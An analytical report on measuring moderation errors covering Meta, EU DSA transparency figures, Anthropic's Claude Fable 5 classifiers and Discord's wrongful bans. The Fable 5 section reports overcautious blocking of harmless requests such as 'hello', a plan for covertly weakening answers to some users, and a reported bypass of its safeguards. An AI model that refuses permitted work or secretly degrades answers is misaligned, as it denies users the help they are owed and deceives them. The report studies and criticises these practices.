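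Someone whose post has just been removed will care about the share of removals that are mistaken, which is one in ten. The smaller figure, the share of all posts removed by mistake, is useful for judging how risky it is to post at all. It is close to the false positive rate because almost all posts follow the rules.

Neither figure includes missed violations. If Facebook removed only the most blatant tenth of what it removes now, its precision would probably rise and its wrongful removals would fall, but many violating posts would stay up. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a change in this direction in early 2025, when removals for hateful content fell sharply after Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations.

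### How Meta estimates precision

Meta's staff label samples of removed content to calculate precision, the share that truly broke the rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements, and the measure covers most enforcement actions but not all. Labelling mistakes could change the result, although Meta says they typically don't. If labellers got 5% of violating items and 5% of non-violating items wrong, a true precision of 90% would be measured as 86%. The measured figure may also be too high, because labellers who know that Meta removed every item in the sample may be inclined to agree with the removals.

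The policies with the most removals largely determine overall precision. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 91%, even though four in ten removals for violence would be wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore estimates precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals, and adds up the results. Publishing those separate precision figures would help outsiders more than publishing the total.

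### A bug, new training and a new labeller

A quarterly average can hide a short failure that affects a very large number of people. In March 2026 Meta reported that its mistakes had stayed at a consistent rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, except when a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period". The announcement gave no dates or count. At the third-quarter rate of about 400,000 wrongful removals a day on Facebook, a doubling that lasted three days would have added 1.2 million. That would have raised the quarter's total of wrongful removals by only 3% and lowered precision by about 0.3 percentage points.

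Prevalence should supply what precision leaves out, since it counts the violating content that people still see. But Meta's prevalence figures have moved for several different reasons, as its series for violent and graphic content on Facebook illustrates:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| First, 2025 | about 0.09% | Partly its efforts to make fewer mistakes |
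| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewers' training and workflows |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The measured share more than doubled in fifteen months. Changes in how reviewers are trained to label the samples account for some of the increase, but Meta hasn't published how much. The same changes apparently raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025. If the new labels are more accurate, the old figures left out about a third of the nudity.

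Stricter labellers can also make precision look better. They find more violations in a sample of views, which raises prevalence, and if they also label the samples of removals, they will judge more of those removals correct. In its latest report, for the first half of 2026, Meta gives precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. On Instagram, that would mean the share of wrong removals fell from about 13% to 8%. Some of this gain is probably real, but the published figures don't show how much.

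Meta's plan to have AI measure prevalence as well as enforce the rules is a bigger change in who labels posts. Related models may miss the same violations, and a prevalence sample contains only content that enforcement has left up. Suppose people upload 1,000 violating posts, and a model recognises 900 of them, which Meta removes. The remaining 100 are the posts that the model classifies as non-violating. If the same model then labels the sample, it will find no violations, however good its recall was in testing. A different model would find some of the 100, but fewer than its test results suggest if it tends to miss similar posts. Meta could guard against this by having people label a random part of each sample and publishing their figure beside the AI's.

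### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It depends on the moderation system's mistakes, but also on who appeals and how the appeal reviewers decide:

overturn rate = (wrongful removals reversed + correct removals reversed) ÷ (wrongful removals appealed + correct removals appealed).

Two hypothetical systems each remove 10,000 posts with 90% precision, so each makes 9,000 correct removals and 1,000 wrongful ones. In both cases, half the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal. System A mostly removes spam, and 2% of the spammers appeal. System B mostly removes insults, and 20% of the people who wrote them appeal because they feel justified.

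| | Wrongful removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Decisions reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System A, perfect reviewers | 500 | 180 | 500 | 74% |
| System B, perfect reviewers | 500 | 1,800 | 500 | 22% |
| System A, reluctant reviewers | 500 | 180 | 309 | 45% |

Systems A and B make the same number of mistakes, but System A looks more than three times as error-prone. In the bottom row, the reviewers reverse only 60% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones. This lowers System A's overturn rate to 45%, although 200 more users whose posts were wrongly removed lose their appeals. If the model that removed the posts also decided the appeals, it might reverse none of its removals, and its overturn rate of zero would suggest that it had made no mistakes.

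Something close to this appears in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union in the first half of 2025. The percentages below follow from its counts:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
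| Adult nudity | 2.88 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 23.80 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Appeals over cybersecurity succeeded eight times as often as appeals over hateful conduct, but Facebook restored the same share of its removals in both categories. These figures are approximate because some appeals and restorations concern posts that Facebook removed in an earlier period.

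Restoration counts also leave out many errors. If Meta's global precision of about 90% also applied in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 2.4 million of the 23.8 million removals were wrong, and Facebook restored at most a third of those after an appeal. Some restorations don't correct an error, because Meta also restores content when circumstances change. It sometimes restores content without an appeal, and it doesn't allow appeals in cases of extreme safety concern.

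The European report also gives an "automation overturn rate", which has a different denominator. It is the share of everything removed automatically that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for Facebook posts it was higher in every one of the EU's 24 official languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. This is probably because the overall rate includes accounts. In those six months, Facebook's automated systems closed 105 million accounts, mostly for breaches of account integrity, and removed 19 million posts. Facebook restored fewer than 1% of all the accounts it closed. Meta rightly calls the rate only an approximate indicator of accuracy. The gap between languages is a good reason to check samples in Maltese and Italian, but it doesn't prove that the models are worse in those languages, because Maltese and Italian speakers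 may appeal more often.

Trends in appeals are also hard to interpret. Meta reported that appeals and restorations fell in early 2025 as it removed less content, but fewer removals would reduce both even if Meta made mistakes at the same rate. Both could also fall because appealing has become harder. Meta employees quoted by Harrison Dupré in November 2026 said that users now have more trouble getting a wrongful removal corrected.

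#### Appeals outside the company

Across the EU, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Outside review removes one source of bias, because the platform isn't judging its own decision, but these disputes are an even more selective sample than internal appeals.

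Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the work of one such body from April 2025 to March 2026. In disputes over removed posts where it could see the content, the centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of 341 cases, TikTok in 49% of 83 and Instagram in 47% of 167. With so few cases, the differences between platforms could be due to chance. The cases come from unusually determined users, so these rates don't mean that half of all removals are wrong.

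The Centre also takes appeals from people who reported a post that the platform then left up. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, and in 70% of those about hate speech. These decisions are a rare source of outside evidence about missed violations. They can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many violating posts went unreported or how many people accepted the platform's decision without appealing.

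In 72% of its decisions, mainly about suspended accounts, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. The Centre's 59% overturn rate excludes these decisions, and including them would raise it to 88%. The 59% could be too high or too low, depending on which cases the platforms chose to send.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

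The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language. Companies must also report how many complaints they received, how long they took to handle them and how many decisions they reversed.

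*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turned these duties into a common template. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each type of moderation system. They must also explain how they calculated the figures and give some measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to violating content. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a test set, a sampling method or a margin of error. It also requires recall "for automatically removed content", which is a contradiction if taken literally, because recall depends on missed violations and those are not among the removals. Each company has to decide where to look for missed violations.

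Article 17 also requires a platform to give users reasons when it restricts their content, and to disclose any use of automated means. The platform sends a record of the decision to a public database. Under Article 20, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be made solely by automated means. The law thus allows full automation of the original decision but not of the complaint decision. Supervision could still mean that one employee approves thousands of decisions drafted by a model.

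In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). An overturn rate from an ineffective appeals process would be especially hard to trust.

### Eight platforms under one template

The first reports under the template came out in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures of eight large platforms. The right-hand column below is not from the reports. It is the share of violating items that each company's test data must have contained if all three of its figures describe the same items:

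| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
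| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The calculation divides the overall error rate by the number of errors per violating item:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision).

The results differ so much that the definitions can't be the same. Facebook's figures fit a sample in which violations are rare, as they are on the live service. TikTok's fit a sample with almost no innocent posts that its systems correctly left alone. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same decisions, because accuracy could not be below about 89% with that precision and recall. Snapchat's owner, Snap, published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) five weeks after the first version, so anyone citing its figures should say which version they used.

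TikTok's recall figure is probably the share of removals that were automated, rather than recall in the usual sense. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure as in the recall column. If TikTok calculated it that way, the figure leaves out every violation that nobody found. Suppose TikTok removed 1,000 violating videos, 938 of them automatically, and missed another 1,000. The automated share would still be 93.8%, but the automated systems' recall would be 47%. In that case, comparing TikTok's 93.8% with Facebook's recall of 52% doesn't show whose models find more violations.

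YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean that its automated systems miss 998 or 999 of every 1,000 violations. That is hard to believe, because automated systems detect most of the videos YouTube removes, and its reported recall for advertisements was 99.96%. The figure for users' content must rest on some unusual definition. Accuracy also means little when violations are rare. A system that never flagged anything would have been 98.9% accurate on the data for users' content.

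The template's effect also shows up within one company. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template applied, and 91.8% for the second half. A change of definition is a much more likely explanation for this drop than a sudden tenfold increase in errors.

Facebook's 96% covers automated moderation in the EU, while the roughly 90% precision in Meta's own integrity reports covers removals worldwide by both machines and people, so the two figures don't contradict each other. They would be comparable only if Meta also published its automated precision outside the EU and the precision of its human removals.

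The breakdown by language is incomplete too. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. This is a more modest claim than saying error rates can be compared, but Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the volumes too. LinkedIn reported 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the public database held records of only 150,000. For YouTube, excluding advertisements, the figures were 30 million and 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions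 in the database as fully automated. The common format is still an improvement, because it let three researchers use a program to find these mismatches across 630 million records.

### How much platforms should disclose

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants companies to say when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, and publish the results of human rights assessments (York and McSherry, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, July 2026). It asks for particular attention to conflict zones and to languages with little training data. The EFF also wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly, after hearing the user's account of the context, which is stricter than the supervision EU law requires.

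Their leading example is a leaked Meta document, according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, rather than that Meta deleted three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. The figure is several years old and doesn't describe Meta's current models. But an error rate like that in one language and one policy would barely change a global precision of 91%, so EFF's demand for separate audits is well founded.

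Platforms give some practical reasons for publishing less. Meta says technical limitations prevent it from separating some Facebook figures from Instagram's. In its EU report, Google blames problems with its user counts on unclear official guidance and privacy limits on tracking people across devices. When Appeals Centre Europe asks for disputed content, platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, even though the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed were enough. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* accuses platforms of often refusing to give details or making misleading statements, and then complaining that civil society doesn't understand how they work.

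Platforms also have good security reasons not to disclose everything. A spammer who knows the exact threshold can write messages that score just below it, and one who learns that a classifier has 30% recall in Latvian has a reason to post in Latvian. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the posts in a test sample, especially private messages or intimate images.

These arguments justify withholding thresholds, the posts themselves and perhaps the weakest results for small languages until the company has fixed them, but not definitions or sample sizes. A platform could draw one random sample of posts and publish four counts for each major policy: violations removed, violations left up, innocent posts removed and innocent posts left up. For rare violations, it could sample removals more heavily and publish the weights. Anyone could then calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate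 the same way for every company.

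## A classifier retuned after launch: Claude Fable 5

Units matter as much in error figures for AI assistants as they do in Meta's. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the model's safety classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. By the next day, users were complaining that Fable 5 had blocked "hello" and "What is protein?". Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and it spent the summer adjusting them.

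### Fallbacks and the safety margin

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is unusually good at hacking and biology. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, much like the system Anthropic ran silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

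In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model does little harm, which justifies a low threshold. If giving a student an answer from the weaker model is a millionth as bad as helping somebody build a biological weapon, Anthropic should divert any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Almost all the diverted requests will then be harmless.

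Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against disguised requests. Dangerous requests are further from the boundary, so a disguise that fools the classifier slightly will usually get only requests in the margin past it.

Anthropic accepted the false positives to release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative was getting Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That argument is good in the case of programmers,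 who gained a stronger model. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves out

The rate per session can differ greatly from the rate per request. If each request independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of 50-request sessions will include at least one flag. One flag can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, in which case the original message may trigger the classifier again.

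Anthropic published the launch estimate on the day the model became generally available and said it was based on early data, so the data probably came mostly from people with early access. The outside testers it named included a payments company and a trading firm. If biologists were rarer among people with early access than among later users, the estimate was too low for the public launch.

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request to quantify refusals, and concludes that the false positive rate could be above or below 5%. The rate is unlikely to be much above 5% if Anthropic's estimate was right, because nearly all sessions are harmless. But an average over all sessions doesn't measure how often the classifiers stop a particular kind of user.

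Suppose people use Fable 5 for a million sessions, and 3% of those sessions belong to people who work in biology or medicine:

| | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology and medicine | 30,000 | 27,000 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 23,000 | 2.4% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

In a hypothetical example, a programmer might see a fallback in one session out of 40, and a doctor in nine out of ten. A split like this was likely at launch because Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back.

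### Complaints and outside tests

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one in which the only message was "hello!". According to Hyrax (2026), this happened in six sessions in a row, and Famulare blamed the fixed text that Claude Code sends with each request, such as its instructions and descriptions of available tools. Something particular to his account or set-up probably contributed, because if text common to all users were the only cause, nearly everyone would have had the same problem.

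Anthropic's help page confirms that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results. An offline test that contained only users' messages would have missed this kind of error. To find it, a team has to test complete requests from a varied group of real accounts.

Other errors look more like overreactions to single words. Claburn cites an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier, and a user who could not get help editing a security architect's résumé. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" caused a fallback one day and got a normal answer soon after.

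Some of these cases are classifier errors, while others follow from a broad rule. Flagging "hello" is an error because no sensible reading of the rules would cover it. But "What is protein?" is a biology question, and the classifier is meant to catch nearly all biology. Relabelling examples and retraining can fix the errors, but questions like the one about protein will be flagged until the company changes the rule.

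Benchmarks give a better idea than individual complaints of how unevenly the blocks fell. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from several outside testers, and *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) adds a test of diagnosing rare diseases:

| Test | Subject | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---:|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mixed tasks | about 8% |
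| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| RareBench | Rare diseases | 99.4% |

The test questions are much harder and more scientific than ordinary traffic, so none of these rates applies to users in general. But they show that an average across fields can hide a near-total block in one of them. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of RareBench's 1,122 cases, and only six of its responses could be scored. Its published score of 0.36% is low because of these refusals and doesn't measure its medical skill. The score matches four correct diagnoses out of all 1,122 cases, so the model may have got four of the six scored responses right.

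Results from the testing company Vals AI show how much Fable 5's score can depend on what happens after a classifier flags a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. A student using the app would hardly have noticed a loss of accuracy, but a developer without a fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

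The difference between the app and the developer service also caused confusion. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* found no sign of a fallback in any of 1,945 refusals and concluded that Anthropic's description was wrong. A simpler explanation, given in the System Card, is that requests through the developer service don't fall back by default.

### From hidden to visible handling

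For most flagged subjects, Anthropic told users when it switched models. When users asked for help developing frontier AI models, however, it planned to let Fable 5 answer but secretly make it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

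Those two small percentages don't show how often the affected organisations would get a deliberately weakened answer, because that depends on how much traffic they produce. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, up to 30% of their requests would get one. The share would be at most 1.5% if they were large customers that produced 2% of traffic.

Researchers objected strongly, mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who called the policy "secret sabotage" and "appalling". Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy". Within 48 hours of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others.

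Anthropic's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), is that people who can see a block can reword a request until it gets through, so the classifier has to cover a wider range of requests. A narrow classifier with very few false positives may be enough when the block is hidden, because people don't know what to change. Anthropic therefore warned that making the safeguard visible would produce more false positives for a while.

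Hidden handling does harm that its false positive rate doesn't measure, because anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning may suspect interference, even when there was none. thezvi argues that if users have that worry on 3% of queries, the damage is far greater than that of openly switching models in 0.3% of cases, a rate ten times the original estimate. This seems right, although the 3% is only an illustration.

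Secrecy would also have removed one of the main ways to find errors. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags and uses the reports to tune its classifiers. Users can't report flags they don't know about, so the hidden system would have generated few complaints even if it had made many mistakes. Outsiders couldn't have checked the 0.03% estimate either.

Famulare described the switches in Claude Code as silent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that the tool recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. An ordinary programmer would probably miss a block recorded only in a log.

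### The July classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic, however, judged that the bypass had exposed only low-risk capabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

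Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Even a small increase could affect many people, because programming is one of the model's main uses. If programmers send 10 million harmless requests a day and the false positive rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, 10,000 more of those requests will fall back each day.

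The 99% figure is recall on one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch a different one. Since Anthropic considered the newly blocked behaviour low-risk, the direct safety benefit was probably modest. Programmers faced more interruptions, but they had just spent more than two weeks without the model. If the extra classifier helped persuade the government to lift the controls, most of them would probably have accepted the interruptions.

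### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution (its list of rules) with much more detail on harmless uses, and had asked internal and outside experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

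The new classifier lets through most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and more clinical work than before. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Opus 5.

If the requests that the revision let through were harmless, at least about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard. The reduction is a large improvement for users, and it suggests that a few more weeks of work on the rules and training data before launch could have avoided much of the launch margin.

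But a fall in fallbacks can't show whether the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A team can always reduce flags by raising the threshold. Suppose users send 200 truly harmful biology requests, and the launch classifier catches 195 of them among 100,000 fallbacks:

| | Fallbacks | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch classifier | 100,000 | 195 | 5 |
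| Better classifier | 15,000 | 195 | 5 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 15,000 | 120 | 80 |

Both of the lower rows have 85% fewer fallbacks. In the first, innocent users benefit without any loss of safety, while in the second, the number of missed harmful requests rises sixteenfold. Anthropic's description of its retraining makes the first much more likely, and its statement that the classifier "generally" catches harmful requests implies that it ran some test of recall. Without a recall figure, outsiders can't tell how close the result came to either row.

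On 30 June Anthropic published how often the new cybersecurity classifier caught the target behaviour, but not how many more harmless requests it blocked. In August it published the reduction in fallbacks, but no miss rate. Both figures are needed to judge either change, because a classifier can improve on one by getting worse on the other.

Anthropic could measure the miss rate by running the old and new biology classifiers on the same known harmful requests, including disguised ones. If the new classifier missed none of 300 independent examples, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for requests of that kind would be about 1%. Anthropic has a security reason to withhold the examples and any detailed breakdown that would show attackers the weakest subject. An overall miss rate would reveal much less, and a government tester could confirm it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had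 already tested both the old and the new versions of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

The 85% may also differ from the reduction that users saw. Biologists whom the launch classifier had blocked had good reason to take their work elsewhere, so traffic from before the revision would include too few of their requests. If the number of biology requests tripled once the model became useful for them, and the mix of requests stayed the same, total fallbacks would fall by only 55%.

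The improvement was also uneven across users. Suppose that of every 100 earlier fallbacks, 80 came from the general public and 20 from professional biologists. If the revision removed 79 of the first group and 6 of the second, total fallbacks would fall by 85%, but biologists' fallbacks would fall by only 30%. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

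Anthropic's help page gives a similar warning for later Fable models and tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity. It says that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development. The page gives no rates and doesn't define "false positive rate". If it means the share of all harmless requests that the classifier flags, the rate could be low even if the classifier blocks most of what virologists ask, because virologists send so few of all harmless requests.

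Better rules can't fully solve this problem, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same words. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program instead considers who is asking, and gives verified professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Suppose a virology question has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful when it comes from the public and a one-in-a-million chance when it comes from a verified researcher. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the researcher gets an answer and an anonymous user gets a fallback.

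## Wrongful bans and what monitoring missed

A wrong flag on Claude Fable 5 usually means that one answer comes from a weaker model. On Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, wrong flags got about 8,400 accounts banned between May and early July 2026. The bans stayed in place even after Discord's own staff had found nothing wrong.

### Discord's bug

Discord explained the failure in a series of posts on X, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). Its software compares uploads with known harmful material and flags anything similar enough. This kind of matching makes mistakes, so the software is supposed to pause the user's uploads while a member of the Trust and Safety team looks at the image. A bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug stopped bans from lifting automatically, so they "just stayed in place" after staff had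 "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

By Discord's account, human review took place, but the ban came first and the reviewer's verdict had no effect on it. Some reports got this wrong. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the images as "bypassing human review", and LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) also reports that the bug skipped this step. But staff could not have cleared the accounts without reviewing them. Discord may have added to the confusion by writing that a person "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". That was untrue of these bans, and it isn't strictly true of the intended process either, since pausing someone's uploads is an action.

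Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May onwards and 200 more over one weekend in early July. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked only those 200 to grid-like images such as chessboards and said the others had posted "other benign images", so headlines about a ban on grids describe about 2% of the cases. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that Discord permanently suspended one user for alleged child sexual abuse material after the user posted a Minecraft screenshot.

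Discord hasn't explained why grids matched harmful material. LevelUp mentions speculation that offenders have used grids to disguise illegal images. It's also possible that the fingerprint of a very regular image contains little detail, so that many unrelated grids have similar fingerprints.

If the earlier bans were spread evenly from 1 May, there were about 130 a day. The 200 bans that weekend come to about 100 a day, so the weekend was no worse than the weeks before it. It probably drew attention because the users banned then could see what they had in common. People who lose their accounts over unrelated holiday photos have no easy way to find one another.

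### Why accuracy measures missed it

Here is an invented day on a service with the same bug. The number of cleared accounts is close to Discord's average.

| | Intended process | With the bug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Uploads paused | 300 | 0 |
| Violations confirmed by reviewers | 170 | 170 |
| Accounts cleared by reviewers | 130 | 130 |
| Accounts banned | 170 | 300 |
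| Cleared accounts restored | 130 | 0 |
| Precision of the flags | 57% | 57% |

The matching software makes the same mistakes in both columns, so its precision, recall and flag rate don't change. An offline test or a silent run would give the same results before and after the bug appeared, because neither carries out the actions. Daily prevalence estimates would barely change either, since a few thousand innocent accounts are a tiny share of over 200 million monthly users.

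A precision of 57% is acceptable for a brief pause that a person soon reviews, but it is far too low for a ban. The bug triggered bans, the most severe penalty, at a threshold that Discord had presumably chosen for a mild one.

Checking a sample of the bans, as Meta does with its removals, could have revealed the fault, but only if the sample was well designed. Suppose the service banned a million accounts over the same two months, mostly for spam. A random sample of 500 would include about four of the 8,200 wrongful bans. Whoever checked the sample might attribute those four errors to ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

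### Following an account from flag to reversal

The easiest check compares the list of accounts that reviewers have cleared with the list of accounts under a ban. After a few minutes for processing, no account should still be banned because of a flag that reviewers have cleared. Every match is an error, so the check needs no labelling or statistical test. On Discord, it would have raised an alarm when a reviewer cleared the first banned account in May.

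Counting accounts at every stage finds more kinds of fault than comparing lists. The number flagged should equal the number paused, and every paused account should reach a reviewer and receive a verdict. In the table, pauses fall to zero and bans equal flags, which anyone looking at those rows would notice on the first day. The counts would also reveal flags that never reach the review queue, which the comparison of lists can't find because nobody has cleared those accounts.

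These counts have to be kept separately for each type of flag and action. A service that bans a million accounts in two months bans about 16,000 a day. The 130 extra bans in the example would raise the daily total by 0.8%, probably less than it varies from one day to the next.

Recording the software version with each action makes faults visible sooner, particularly if the team releases new software to a small share of users first. Suppose the faulty version handles 5% of the flags in the example, or 15 a day, and all 15 end in a ban. Under the old version, 57% of flags ended in a ban, and at that rate all 15 would do so on only about one day in 5,000. One day's data would be enough to justify stopping the release, after six or seven wrongful bans.

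Appeals provide a slower signal. If a fifth of the wrongly banned users appeal, the service gets 26 extra appeals a day. It would probably miss them among 2,000 appeals about bans of all kinds, but would notice them if it separately counted appeals that follow an image match, which normally number ten a day. The software could also check whether a reviewer had already cleared the person appealing and, if so, restore the account without making the user wait for a second review.

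All these checks rely on the service's own records, which the same bug could corrupt. If the software had banned an account but recorded a pause, the counts would have balanced. A test account avoids this problem because the service treats it as it would a user's account. The team adds the fingerprint of a harmless, specially made picture to the matching database and has the test account upload the picture. A script then confirms that the account can no longer upload but can still log in. After a reviewer clears the picture, the script confirms that uploads work again. A second test account can go through a confirmed violation, a ban, an appeal and a reversal.

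The test must continue through the reversal, because one of Discord's two faults appeared only after the review. It must also use the same software path as ordinary accounts, without the exemptions that staff accounts often have.

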